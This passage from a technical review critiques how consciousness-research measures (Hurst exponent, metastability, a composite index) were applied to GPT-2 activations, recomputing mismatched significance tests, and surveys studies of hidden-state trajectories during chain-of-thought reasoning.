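M measures changes in timing across channels. Ugail and Howard first pass each channel through a band-pass filter, which keeps fluctuations of 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token, or one cycle every 7 to 20 tokens. They run the filter forwards and then backwards over the series so that it does not shift the waves in time.

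A Hilbert transform then turns each filtered channel into a rotating arrow. The length of the arrow is the current strength of the wave, and its angle θ(t), the phase, gives the position within the cycle, such as peak or trough. The alignment of N channels at token t is

R(t) = |(1/N) Σⱼ exp(iθⱼ(t))|

R(t), which physicists call the Kuramoto order parameter, is the length of the average arrow after setting every arrow to length 1. With four channels, R is 1 if all the phases are equal, 0.5 if three arrows point one way and one points the opposite way, and 0 if two point one way and two point the opposite way. M is the standard deviation of R(t) over the recording.

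Suppose every channel follows a perfect wave with a period of ten tokens, each with its own fixed delay. The arrows all turn by 36 degrees per token, so the angles between them never change. R therefore stays constant and M is 0, whether the channels are in step or spread around the circle.

A real loop meets this condition only at certain lengths. A repeating series contains its basic frequency and whole multiples of it. If the loop is between about 7 and 13 tokens long, only the basic frequency falls within the band, and M should be close to 0. In longer loops, several multiples fall within the band, and R can rise and fall during each pass even though the text repeats perfectly. In loops of six tokens or fewer, the band contains none of the repetition, only the rest of the signal. R does not depend on the strength of a wave, so this residue counts as much as a strong rhythm would.

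### What M is when nothing is coordinated

*Metastable oscillatory modes emerge from synchronization in the brain spacetime connectome* treats a steady R as a sign of a stable state, whether synchronous or asynchronous, and a fluctuating R as a sign of metastability. However, with a finite number of channels, R also fluctuates when the phases are independent.

The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Let each of N phases be random and independent, with every angle equally likely. The horizontal part of each arrow is cos θ, which has mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the same holds for the vertical part. Averaging N arrows divides the variance by N, so both parts of the average arrow have variance 1/(2N). For large N they are nearly normal and independent, and the length R then follows a Rayleigh distribution, with

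mean of R = √(π / (4N)) and mean of R² = 1/N

The variance is the second value minus the square of the first, 1/N − π/(4N), so

M by chance = √((4 − π) / (4N))

For N = 128 channels, the formula gives an M of 0.041, with R averaging 0.078. It gives 0.058 for 64 channels and 0.116 for 16, so values of M from recordings with different numbers of channels are not comparable. Every regime in the GPT-2 study had an average M between 0.039 and 0.041.

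Channels can be rigidly locked together when M is low and completely uncoordinated when M is moderate, as Ugail and Howard's simulated 16-channel EEG shows. In the seizure state, one shared drive moves the channels together, and M is 0.001. In the non-conscious state, the channels have no network coupling, and M is 0.112, close to the chance value of 0.116. In the simulated waking state, M is 0.242.

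The 128 channels of a language model are unlikely to be independent, since they all respond to the same text. If they consisted of 16 sets of eight identical copies, for instance, the chance value would be 0.116 instead of 0.041. Researchers can use surrogate data to estimate the chance value without assuming independence in the original recording. Sheheitli, Hermosillo and colleagues (2026), in *Metastability of resting-state bold fMRI as a reliable biomarker*, randomised the phases in brain scans, which kept the frequency content of each region's signal but destroyed the timing relations between regions. M averaged 0.176 in the real data and 0.106 in the surrogates, so the brain signals did contain coordination, but more than half of the measured value would have appeared without it.

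Even a value well above chance does not show that a system is metastable in the stricter sense, which requires it to keep moving between weakly stable states. *Quantitative evaluation of simulated functional brain networks in graph theoretical analysis* acknowledges that its simple model of coupled oscillators lacks true metastability, even though R varies, and uses the term only because it is customary.

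Short recordings also make M imprecise. A filtered signal changes slowly, so neighbouring values of R are nearly equal. A band 0.1 cycles per token wide gives roughly one independent arrangement of phases every ten tokens, or about 26 in a series of 256. At the chance level for 128 channels, the standard error of M is therefore about 0.006 for a single run and still about 0.0015 for the average of fifteen runs.

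### Combining H and M

H_eff and M have different scales, so Ugail and Howard standardise both before combining them. They take the values from all 75 runs, fifteen in each of five regimes, subtract the overall mean and divide by the overall standard deviation. The composite index is

Ψ′ = 0.5 × z(H_eff) + 0.5 × z(M)

where z is the standardised value. The average of Ψ′ over all 75 runs is zero by construction, so a negative value only means below average for this set of runs. Ugail and Howard accordingly call it a relative index.

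The choice of regimes can reverse a ranking. Suppose regime A has an H_eff 0.05 higher than regime B but an M 0.002 lower. If the pooled standard deviations are 0.05 for H_eff and 0.001 for M, A's index is 0.5 lower than B's. If a third regime with very unusual values of M is added, and it raises the standard deviation of M to 0.004 but doesn't change that of H_eff, A's index becomes 0.25 higher than B's, although neither recording has changed. Standardising also enlarges tiny differences. A gap of 0.001 in M counts as a full unit if the pooled standard deviation is 0.001.

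### Time measured in tokens

EEG equipment typically takes 250 to 1,000 samples per second, so 256 samples would cover at most about one second. Sheheitli and colleagues used 30 minutes of scanning as a benchmark for how repeatable M is in one person. A GPT-2 recording has no length in seconds, but the statistical problem is the same because the series contains only 13 to 38 cycles of the waves M depends on.

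The choice of band is harder to defend than in EEG. The alpha band surrounds a visible peak in the spectrum of many people's EEG, which is evidence that a rhythm exists there. Ugail and Howard did not base their band of 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token on a comparable peak, and a band-pass filter produces wave-like output even from random noise. They recommend repeating the analysis with other bands, such as 0.03 to 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.25, but their own robustness checks vary the layers, channels and random seeds, not the band.

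Preprocessing also affects these measures. Dividing each channel by its own standard deviation removes differences in activation size between regimes. If activations nearly stop changing during a long run of one token, this step scales up the small remaining variation, including any drift from GPT-2's position vectors, to match the variation in ordinary text. The filter and the Hilbert transform use the whole series, so the phase at token 100 depends partly on later tokens, even though causal attention prevents those tokens from affecting the hidden state at token 100.

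H and M do not distinguish effects that come through the text from effects that come through the computation. Text has its own rhythms, because sentence endings, line breaks and list markers recur. In a list with ten-token lines, line breaks recur at 0.1 cycles per token, in the middle of the band, and many channels are likely to follow that rhythm. The same unaltered network could therefore give quite different values of H and M for a list and a paragraph of prose.

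## One experiment that compares all five conditions

In January 2026, Ugail and Howard published an experiment that applies H, M and Ψ′ to all five conditions. They generated 75 texts with GPT-2-medium, fifteen per condition, each 256 tokens long. At every token they recorded 32 randomly chosen channels from each of blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, for a total of 128. They number the blocks from 0, so block 10 is the eleventh of 24, and blocks 20 to 23 are the last four.

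The reasoning condition used prompts for structured thought at a temperature of 1. The repetition condition used instructions to repeat a phrase at a temperature of 0.7. The noisy-text condition raised the temperature to 2.5 and sampled from the 200 most likely tokens. The pruning condition removed 12 of the 16 heads in each of the last four blocks, or 48 of the model's 384 heads. The weight-noise condition added random numbers to the weight matrices of the same four blocks. The noise had a tenth of each matrix's standard deviation.

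The reasoning and repetition conditions therefore differ in temperature as well as in prompt. A lower temperature makes a loop last longer, so either the temperature or the prompt could cause a difference between the two conditions.

### The published results

The table gives the average of each measure over fifteen runs. The index column includes the standard error, and the last column is the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the runs.

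| Condition | H | Tuned H | M | Ψ′ | Median Ψ′ | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.721 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.411 ± 0.077 | 0.445 | 0.289 |
| Repetition | 0.672 | 0.891 | 0.039 | −0.575 ± 0.098 | −0.627 | 0.512 |
| High temperature | 0.691 | 0.942 | 0.040 | −0.194 ± 0.063 | −0.210 | 0.336 |
| Pruning | 0.722 | 0.987 | 0.039 | 0.167 ± 0.088 | 0.177 | 0.468 |
| Weight noise | 0.717 | 0.979 | 0.040 | 0.191 ± 0.078 | 0.196 | 0.412 |

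Reasoning has the highest index and repetition has the lowest. Ugail and Howard interpret the reasoning result as a combination of lasting correlations and flexible coordination. They compare repetition to the excessive synchrony of a seizure, and the pruned and noised models to minimally conscious patients, whose brain activity keeps some long-range structure but loses flexibility.

Most of this interpretation depends on M, which hardly varies. All five averages are close to 0.041, the chance value for 128 channels. The value for repetitive text, 0.039, is 95% of the chance value and far above the 0.001 of the simulated seizure.

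Sampling error alone could explain the differences in M. At the chance level, an average of fifteen runs has a standard error of about 0.0015. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.002, which is as large as the biggest gap in the table. The true error could be smaller or larger, because the channels are not independent, and Ugail and Howard do not report how much M varies between runs. They recommend that future studies report this variation, along with separate effect sizes for H and M.

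They attribute the low index for repetition mainly to a small but consistent drop in M. However, M is 0.039 for both repetition and the pruned model, and the pruned model's index is 0.742 higher. Rounding could hide a difference in M of up to 0.001, but tuned H differs by 0.096 between the two conditions, so it is the more obvious cause.

Pruning and reasoning have almost the same tuned H, so the gap between their indices must come mostly from M. The claim that the pruned model has impaired flexibility therefore depends on a difference of about two thousandths.

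The order of the middle conditions also depends on how the two measures are scaled. For the original brain index, Ugail and Howard used min–max scaling, which sets the lowest state to 0 and the highest to 1. Applying that rule to the printed GPT-2 averages, with both measures weighted equally, gives 0.99 for reasoning, 0.71 for weight noise, 0.52 for high temperature, 0.50 for pruning and 0 for repetition. High temperature and pruning, which were 0.36 apart on the published index, are nearly equal here. These figures are rough because M is given to only three decimal places. Reasoning and repetition remain the highest and lowest, but the order of the other three conditions is uncertain.

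### Uneven runs in the repetition condition

The average tuned H for repetition is lower than its average H would suggest. If every repetition run had an exponent of 0.672, the tuning formula would give

exp(−(0.672 − 0.7)² / (2 × 0.15²)) = 0.983

The published average is 0.891. Ugail and Howard applied the tuning curve to each run before averaging. The curve peaks at 0.7 and falls on both sides, so runs scattered around the peak have a lower average score than a single run at their mean H would. The size of that gap therefore gives some indication of how much H varied between runs, which the paper does not report.

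An estimate is possible if the exponents of the runs follow a normal distribution with mean H and standard deviation s. The average tuned score is then

(0.15 / √v) × exp(−(H − 0.7)² / (2v)), with v = 0.15² + s²

Solving for s gives about 0.07 for repetition, 0.05 for high temperature and 0.014 for reasoning. By this calculation, the repetition runs differed from one another about five times as much as the reasoning runs did.

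Loops of different lengths could cause this scatter, because very short loops can have exponents near zero but long ones need not. Ugail and Howard suggest a similar explanation, that the index varies widely in this condition because of the particular tokens the model repeated.

Some of the runs may also never have looped. GPT-2 learned to continue web text and had no training in following instructions, so after "Repeat the following phrase" it may continue with more instructions or an unrelated paragraph instead of repeating the phrase. Ugail and Howard do not report checking how many repetition runs contained a loop, when the loops began or how long their periods were.

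GPT-2 can copy patterns in its context. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested GPT-2-small, a smaller model from the same family, on continuing a pattern already present in the text, and the model succeeded 99.5% of the time. A loop is therefore likely once the context contains a few copies of a phrase. An instruction that contains the phrase only once is a much weaker cue, and at T = 0.7 the first few tokens may determine whether the text becomes repetitive.

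### Significance tests that do not match the table

Ugail and Howard tested the index with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares variation between conditions with variation among runs in the same condition. They report F(4, 70) = 3.75 with p = 0.008, and calculate that the condition explains 18% of the variance in Ψ′.

Their own table implies a much larger F. The squares of the five average indices add up to 0.602. Multiplying by fifteen runs and dividing by four degrees of freedom gives a between-condition variance of 2.26. Each squared standard error times fifteen gives the variance within a condition, and the average of the five is 0.100. The ratio is

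F = 2.26 / 0.100 ≈ 22.6

With that F, the condition would explain 56% of the variance instead of 18%.

The pairwise tests show the same mismatch. A t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference. For reasoning against repetition, the printed values give 0.986 / √(0.077² + 0.098²), or about 7.9, but the paper reports 2.48. The table below repeats this calculation for all four comparisons with reasoning. The recalculated columns use only the printed averages and standard errors. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages in units of the standard deviation.

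| Reasoning against | Reported t | Recalculated t | Reported d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 2.48 | 7.91 | 0.90 | 2.89 |
| High temperature | 4.98 | 6.08 | 1.82 | 2.22 |
| Pruning | 1.66 | 2.09 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Weight noise | 1.60 | 2.01 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The reported tests are consistent with one another. Each d follows from its t, and the 18% follows from F. The reported t values and F could all come from standard errors of about 0.39 for repetition, four times the printed 0.098, and between 0.07 and 0.13 for the other conditions. A standard error of 0.39 would mean a very large spread among the repetition runs, which would fit the estimate from tuned H.

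Standardisation allows another check. Over all 75 runs, standardised tuned H and standardised M each have a variance of 1, so their average has a variance of (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between them. The printed standard errors imply a total variance of about 0.21, which gives r ≈ −0.57, so runs with a high tuned H would tend to have a low M. The spreads implied by the tests give r ≈ 0.4. Both values are possible, but the condition averages suggest a positive correlation, as far as one can tell from rounded figures.

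The interquartile ranges, however, agree with the printed standard errors. In a normal distribution, the interquartile range is 1.35 standard deviations, so a range of 0.512 for repetition implies a standard deviation of 0.38. The printed standard error implies the same value. The averages, standard errors and interquartile ranges are therefore consistent with each other but not with the significance tests. The 75 individual values would show whether the tests or the other statistics are wrong.

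Some conclusions hold with either set of numbers, such as the clear difference between reasoning and high temperature. But the discrepancy matters a great deal for repetition. With t = 7.9, the repetition comparison would be the strongest result in the experiment. The reported p-value, however, is 0.026, and Ugail and Howard say the comparison was not significant after correction for multiple testing. If they corrected for only the four comparisons in the table, the cutoff for the second-smallest p-value would be 0.025, and the result would have missed it by 0.001.

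Neither the reported nor the recalculated statistics reliably separate the altered models from the intact one. The reported p-values are 0.113 for pruning and 0.125 for weight noise. The recalculated t values give p-values of about 0.046 and 0.054, which would also not be significant after correction. Yet the abstract and discussion describe the index as distinguishing reasoning from all four other conditions. Only one of the four reported comparisons was significant.

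The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of pruning or noise. With fifteen runs per condition and a true effect of d = 0.6, a t-test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 44 runs per condition.

Even 44 runs might not be enough if several runs share a prompt. Two texts from the same prompt resemble each other, so they provide less information than two independent ones. For example, if fifteen runs came from five prompts, and runs from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 7.5 independent runs. Ugail and Howard acknowledge the problem and suggest an analysis that treats the prompt as a separate source of variation.

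### Every recorded block was intact

Ugail and Howard altered only blocks 20 to 23 and recorded only blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the recorded blocks and everything below them were the same in all five conditions. Apart from rounding, the intact model would have produced the same activations in those blocks, and the same H, M and Ψ′, if it had been given the texts that the pruned and noised models generated.

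All differences in the table therefore arise from differences in the generated text. The experiment can show that models with altered top blocks write texts that lead to somewhat different activations in lower blocks. Because it never measured the activity of a pruned block, it cannot show that pruning impairs the coordination of a model's internal activity.

The results for subsets of blocks confirm that the index is only loosely related to the damage. Ugail and Howard recomputed the index for the two lower recorded blocks, which they call early, and the two upper ones, which they call late, although all four are in the first half of the network.

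| Condition | Blocks 1 and 4 | Blocks 7 and 10 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.196 | 0.417 | 0.411 |
| Repetition | −0.787 | −0.503 | −0.575 |
| High temperature | −0.048 | −0.247 | −0.194 |
| Pruning | 0.444 | 0.115 | 0.167 |
| Weight noise | 0.194 | 0.219 | 0.191 |

In blocks 1 and 4, the pruned model scores well above the intact one, and weight noise scores almost the same as reasoning. Ugail and Howard write that reasoning remained highest in both subsets, but their figures contradict this. Elsewhere they discuss the exception and warn against reading it as an improvement in early computation. They suggest that the pruned model wrote different tokens, which changed the early activations, or that the index responds to statistical differences between depths.

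Ugail and Howard are right that the text explains the higher score in block 4, but the same explanation applies to blocks 7 and 10, which are also far below the altered blocks. The lower score in block 10 is therefore no more a sign of impairment than the higher score in block 4 is of improvement, since both come from the same texts passing through the same unaltered layers. Ugail and Howard recommend that later experiments record the perturbed blocks directly and control for differences in the output tokens.

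Pruning also left the heads most relevant to repetition in place. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranked GPT-2-medium's heads by how strongly they behave like induction heads. It used random blocks of tokens that appear twice and measured how much each token in the second copy attended to the position just after its earlier occurrence. The top five heads are in layers 7, 9, 11, 12 and 18. None is in the four blocks that Ugail and Howard pruned, so the pruning condition provides little evidence about what happens when a model loses the heads it mainly relies on for copying.

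The details of the pruning code matter too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared two ways of removing heads from GPT-2-small that use the same head numbers but intervene at different points in the block. The effects of individual heads under the two methods correlated at only 0.057, and the two sets of five most important heads did not overlap. One of the methods was an easy mistake to make, and it came from existing code. A mistake of this kind in Ugail and Howard's experiment could not have altered the recorded blocks directly, but it would have changed which texts the pruned model wrote.

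### Channels, prompts and the quality of the text

To check whether the results depend on the choice of channels, Ugail and Howard also recomputed the index on three random selections, each containing a quarter of the channels. The order of the conditions stayed the same, and each condition's index had a standard deviation below 0.08 across selections. With half the channels, the altered models sometimes changed places in the order.

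Five further selections of half the channels gave these ranges for the average index:

| Condition | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.196 | 0.405 |
| Repetition | −0.847 | −0.492 |
| High temperature | −0.241 | −0.054 |
| Pruning | 0.183 | 0.364 |
| Weight noise | 0.191 | 0.319 |

Repetition and high temperature are separate from the other conditions in every selection. The ranges for reasoning, pruning and weight noise overlap almost completely. Ugail and Howard describe consistent separation, which implies that reasoning came first in each selection. This could still be true, but it cannot be established from the ranges.

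These checks all use the same 75 texts. They are good evidence that the index reflects something many channels share, but we would expect this even if the text explained everything, because all the channels respond to the same text. Testing the index on new prompts would be a harder test than testing it on new channels.

The reasoning condition is named for its prompts, and Ugail and Howard report no check of whether the model reasoned well, or at all. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, GPT-2-small got none of 200 arithmetic problems exactly right. This gives some reason to doubt that GPT-2-medium reasoned here, though it is a larger model and its prompts were not necessarily arithmetic. When asked for a proof, GPT-2 may produce text that resembles one only in vocabulary and layout. If so, the high index reflects that style of writing, and an incoherent proof might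 score as high as a valid one.

Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their conditions combine several factors, including the variety of words, the randomness of the output and the periodicity of its tokens, which limits what they can attribute to reasoning. They also list as limitations the short recordings, the empirical choice of frequency band, the random selection of channels and the equal weighting of H and M. They write that whether a higher Ψ′ goes with better performance on any task remains "to be established".

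As of October 2026, there seems to be no independent replication or detailed critique, and no corrected version that resolves the conflict between the table and the tests.

### Consciousness and the press release

The measures come from research on consciousness, but Ugail and Howard describe Ψ′ as a measure of temporal organisation. They deny that it measures consciousness or subjective experience in a language model, and warn against treating a high value as a sign of either.

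WNY Chamber's *No, AI isn't conscious*, a copy of a press release on work by Ugail and Howard, goes further in the opposite direction and presents the research as having found that AI is not conscious. It describes tests on GPT-2 in which the researchers removed components and varied the temperature. It adds that under some conditions the "consciousness-style" score rose after damage, although the output had clearly become worse.

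The five-condition experiment only partly supports this account. The average index fell after both pruning and weight noise, and the only clear rise was in blocks 1 and 4 of the pruned model. Ugail and Howard did not measure output quality in that experiment and list such a comparison as future work. The release refers to two preprints but gives no figures, so it is hard to tell which runs it describes.

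If Ψ′ does not measure consciousness, no value of it can show that a model lacks consciousness either. Ugail argues more narrowly in the same release that a score is an unreliable test for awareness if it can rise when a system is impaired. In the early-block result, for example, the score rose only because the model had written a different text, without any change in the recorded layers.

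## Recordings of activations under reasoning prompts

The reasoning condition had the highest index in Ugail and Howard's experiment, but GPT-2-medium may only have imitated the style of a proof. Larger models do solve multi-step problems, and several groups have recorded their hidden states as they do so. Most of these studies use chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Since a prompt affects activations only through the text, the recordings can show whether activations depend on the text's logic or on the vocabulary, length and layout that come with it.

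### A switching model of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, collected about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight open models. They report using seven benchmarks but list eight, including GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems. From each chain they kept only the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence, which gave about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next.

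They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Forty directions captured about half of the variance. Carson and Reisizadeh chose 40 to keep the model manageable and do not claim that reasoning stays within those directions. However, their appendix gives the relative norm of the remainder as 0.50, which would mean that the 40 directions captured 75% of the variance, not half, because variance is proportional to the square of the norm.

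Their model is a switching linear dynamical system, which divides a series into stretches that each follow a simple rule. The rule for one step is

h(t+1) = h(t) + V(M_z Vᵀh(t) + b_z) + noise

Here t counts sentences, V holds the 40 directions, and z is the current "latent regime", a number from 1 to 4. Each latent regime has its own matrix M, offset b and noise covariance. The bracketed term is the drift, the predictable part of the change, and the noise is the diffusion. Switches between latent regimes follow a table of fixed probabilities. The fitting procedure infers the latent regime, which an experimenter neither observes nor sets, unlike a generation condition such as high temperature.

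That procedure, expectation–maximisation, starts from a guess and alternates two steps. The first step computes how probable each latent regime is at each sentence. Suppose two regimes are equally likely, one predicting a change of +1 and the other −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. An observed change of 0.5 then has a 73% probability of belonging to the first regime. The second step refits each regime's rule by regression, using these probabilities as weights, so this change counts 0.73 towards the first rule and 0.27 towards the second. It also updates the switching probabilities. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving.

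On new chains, the model explained 68% of the variance in the next state according to the text, but 74% according to the table comparing it with simpler versions. A single linear rule explained 51%, or 58% when restricted to the same 40 directions. A version with four regimes but constant drift explained 35%, so the current state contributes more to the prediction than the switching does.

Even the gain from switching may be overstated. Carson and Reisizadeh's formula bases the regime probabilities only on the sentences so far, but they say they computed these probabilities with forward–backward inference, which normally uses the whole series. If the reported scores also used later sentences, the model's input included some information about the state it was predicting.

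### What a latent regime is

A mixture with more components always fits the data at least as well, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Carson and Reisizadeh first removed the single linear trend, then fitted Gaussian mixtures to the residuals. They chose four components using AIC and BIC, which penalise extra parameters. In 40 dimensions, another component with a full covariance matrix adds 861 parameters. With 40,000 steps, adding it improves BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by more than about 4,560, or 0.11 per step.

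Passing this test does not show that a component is a separate mode of reasoning. For example, several Gaussians with the same centre and different widths often best describe a single heavy-tailed distribution. The sizes of the leftover changes had several peaks, which is better evidence for separate groups. But the groups could correspond to kinds of sentence, such as equations and conclusions, or to different benchmarks. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest names such as "systematic decomposition" and "failure loops", but report no blind labelling of sentences to check them.

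The chains are also short, averaging about four steps, which gives little opportunity to observe a switch and the return from it. Carson and Reisizadeh use a standard switching model. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) points out that such models do not explain when switches happen, and proposes a version in which the current state affects the odds of a switch.

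A second experiment inserted misleading prompts into chains of about 50 steps and measured how strongly the language model endorsed a false claim. The fitted model, this time with three latent regimes (factual, transitional and misinformed), predicted the final belief correctly in 88% of cases for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B. This shows that hidden states carry information about how a chain will end, though the misleading text caused the shifts.

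A model fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM-8K explained 73% of the variance on the same task, 65% on a different benchmark and 48% for Mistral-7B on GSM-8K. The last figure is hard to interpret because Llama-2-70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions and Mistral-7B's have 4,096, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they matched them. They also did not fit the model to ordinary prose, so the four latent regimes may not be specific to reasoning.

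*How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) defines states of reasoning by summarising the similarities among the hidden states of all tokens so far, then grouping the steps with K-means, which assigns each step to exactly one of K clusters. The similarity matrix grows with the text, so without a correction for length, a cluster could partly reflect how far the solution has progressed.

### The path through the layers

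In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) studied vertical trajectories, the paths activations take from layer to layer, in Llama 3.1 8B. They used passages from Wikipedia, not reasoning prompts, so their results describe ordinary processing. They recorded the last token's activations before each attention and MLP block, which gave 64 points per trajectory, each with 4,096 values (units).

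Each unit's value at one point correlated strongly with its value at the next, above 0.8 even in early layers. The residual stream is a running sum, so high correlations can arise even when updates are unrelated to the current value. If such an update has q times the current value's variance, the correlation is 1/√(1 + q), so a correlation of 0.8 allows an update with 56% of that variance. This makes the continuity less surprising than Fernando and Guitchounts find it, given their reasoning that nothing in the architecture makes individual units meaningful. The updates also grew with depth, most steeply in the last third of the network, and they describe this growth as acceleration.

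They also plotted each unit's value against its gradient, the rate at which it changes from layer to layer. The average unit made 10.74 turns in this plot, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They interpret the turns as unstable periodic orbits. However, a value that goes up and down at random also turns in such a plot, always in the same direction, because it moves right when the gradient is positive and left when it is negative. If the gradient is half the difference between the two neighbouring values, a random walk turns by about 64 degrees per step on average, or about 11 turns over 64 points. The count they found can therefore be expected without any orbits, and shuffling is too weak a control.

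The claim of attractor-like behaviour comes from an intervention in which Fernando and Guitchounts moved the residual stream to other points in a two-dimensional PCA plane and checked whether later layers brought it back. In their preprint, they report robust recovery after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, and highly variable paths after changes at layer 0. In a later conference abstract, they report a pull towards the initial states at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers, and call the result preliminary. Layer 7 is the only layer at which they report recovery in both accounts. The preprint's test used a single short prompt, and a return within two dimensions need not mean a return in all 4,096 dimensions.

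Layer paths may still contain information about reasoning. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) trained a classifier on them to recognise valid reasoning. After training on one dataset, the classifier worked on tasks with different prompt structures and did better than linear classifiers of single states. This transfer is evidence that the classifier does not rely only on task-specific vocabulary.

### The same logic in different words

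In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the wording of arguments while keeping their logic fixed. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract arguments of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrite each for 20 topics, such as weather and finance, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The models being studied read the resulting 2,430 texts instead of writing their own.

Zhou and colleagues averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens in each step. They compared the resulting paths by position, by velocity (the change from one step to the next) and by curvature. The curvature at a step is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through that point and its two neighbours. The table gives average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B, measured by cosine for position and velocity and by correlation for curvature. The last column gives the similarities after the researchers shuffled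 the steps of each text.

| Measure | Same topic | Same language | Same logic | Same logic, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

Position mainly reflects the language, while curvature is most similar between texts with the same logic. Five other models, up to LLaMA3 8B, showed much the same pattern, with curvature correlations of 0.46 to 0.58 between texts that share the same logic. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models have internalised logical structure.

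But texts with the same logic also share a format. In the weather and finance examples, steps 1 and 2 are both "if... then" sentences, steps 4 and 5 state simple facts, and the later steps cite earlier ones by number, as in "from [1] and [5]". A network that responded only to sentence type and numbered references would also produce matching turns. Shuffling doesn't rule this out, because it disrupts the order of the sentence types as well as the order of the argument. A better control would apply the same shuffle to every version of an argument. The sentence types would still line up across versions, but the argument would be out of order, so a high correlation would suggest that the match comes from format.

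### Repeated templates and longer contexts

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between successive token-to-token changes in Gemma-2-27B's activations. A straight path has an angle of 0 degrees, while a path through unrelated vectors of equal length averages about 120 degrees. The paper defines straightening as the drop in this angle between the first layer and a later one. On 600 natural passages, straightening peaked in layers 15 to 25. Shuffling the tokens reduced it, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain it.

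In another task, Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and gave the model random walks between neighbouring words. They then measured the path over a new five-word walk, placed either early or late in the text. The path was straighter for late walks, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the model had also learned to favour neighbouring words. Including the test walk once earlier in the context made almost no difference (0.007 standard deviations), so copying that walk can't explain the effect. Both conditions use the same vocabulary, but the walk's position in the text differs.

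With few-shot prompts, which give solved examples before a new question, however, straightening appeared only where the prompt repeated a template, and it did not correlate with whether the model solved the task. This is a problem for any comparison between structured and free-form prompts, because numbered steps and recurring labels can change the geometry of a trajectory without changing the quality of the reasoning.

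### The effect of length

Harder problems lead to longer solutions, and length alone changes many measures of the path of hidden states. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) studied directness, which is the distance between the first and last hidden states divided by the length of the path between them. If all n steps were independent and of equal size, the distance would grow with √n and the path length with n, so directness would be about 1/√n, or 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

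The study compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models without this training, using 500 problems in each of three fields. It estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. To correct for length, it fitted directness against the logarithm of solution length, separately for each model and layer, and correlated the residuals with difficulty. On programming problems from Codeforces, this correction changed the median correlation for the reasoning models from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had less direct paths overall, but more direct paths than their solution length predicted.

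| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Comparison models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (Codeforces) | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logical satisfiability (SATBench) | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups differ clearly only in programming. That difference remained after several corrections for length, though its size varied, and it appeared in correct and incorrect solutions analyzed separately. Two estimates of intrinsic dimension also depended on length, and they distinguished the groups less well after correction. Ugail and Howard avoided this problem by making every text 256 tokens long.

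The programming result could still come from differences in the text the models wrote. Reasoning models write in a different style, and Gjølbye and colleagues found that stronger effects accompanied more changes of strategy and more expressions of uncertainty. They acknowledge that a solution's content can affect the shape of its path. Each model processed only its own solutions, so running the reasoning models' solutions through the comparison models would be a useful next step.

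*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same question, measuring both at the same relative point, such as halfway through. This controls for the question and the length of the attempts, but not for their wording.

### Intrinsic dimension and direct answers

The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. One way to estimate it is to count each point's neighbours, since doubling the search radius in a d-dimensional cloud of even density multiplies their number by 2^d. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to each point's 20 nearest neighbours, using up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 GSM8K problems. Thirty tokens often cover only the opening of a solution, where the wording tends to be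 formulaic, so a low dimension could reflect stock phrases.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) compared written solutions with direct answers to the same problems, which it obtained by adding "Only output the answer." to the prompt. The number of PCA directions needed to explain 80% of the variance was similar in both formats, but the model's uncertainty about the next token was much lower with written steps. However, the direct-answer figures come from the first generated token alone, whereas a written solution contains many easy tokens, such as numbers copied from the question. The lower average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the steps made the answer itself easier to predict.

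Intervening on recorded states can test whether they affect what the model does next. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) transferred hidden states from written-out solutions into other runs across 25 tasks, then used the successful and unsuccessful transfers to find a separate direction for each question. With the weights fixed, rotating a single hidden state along this direction made the model reason even though the prompt asked for a direct answer, and in far fewer tokens. The rotation first changes the model's computation, but later hidden states also reflect the new text.

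## Recordings of models caught in loops

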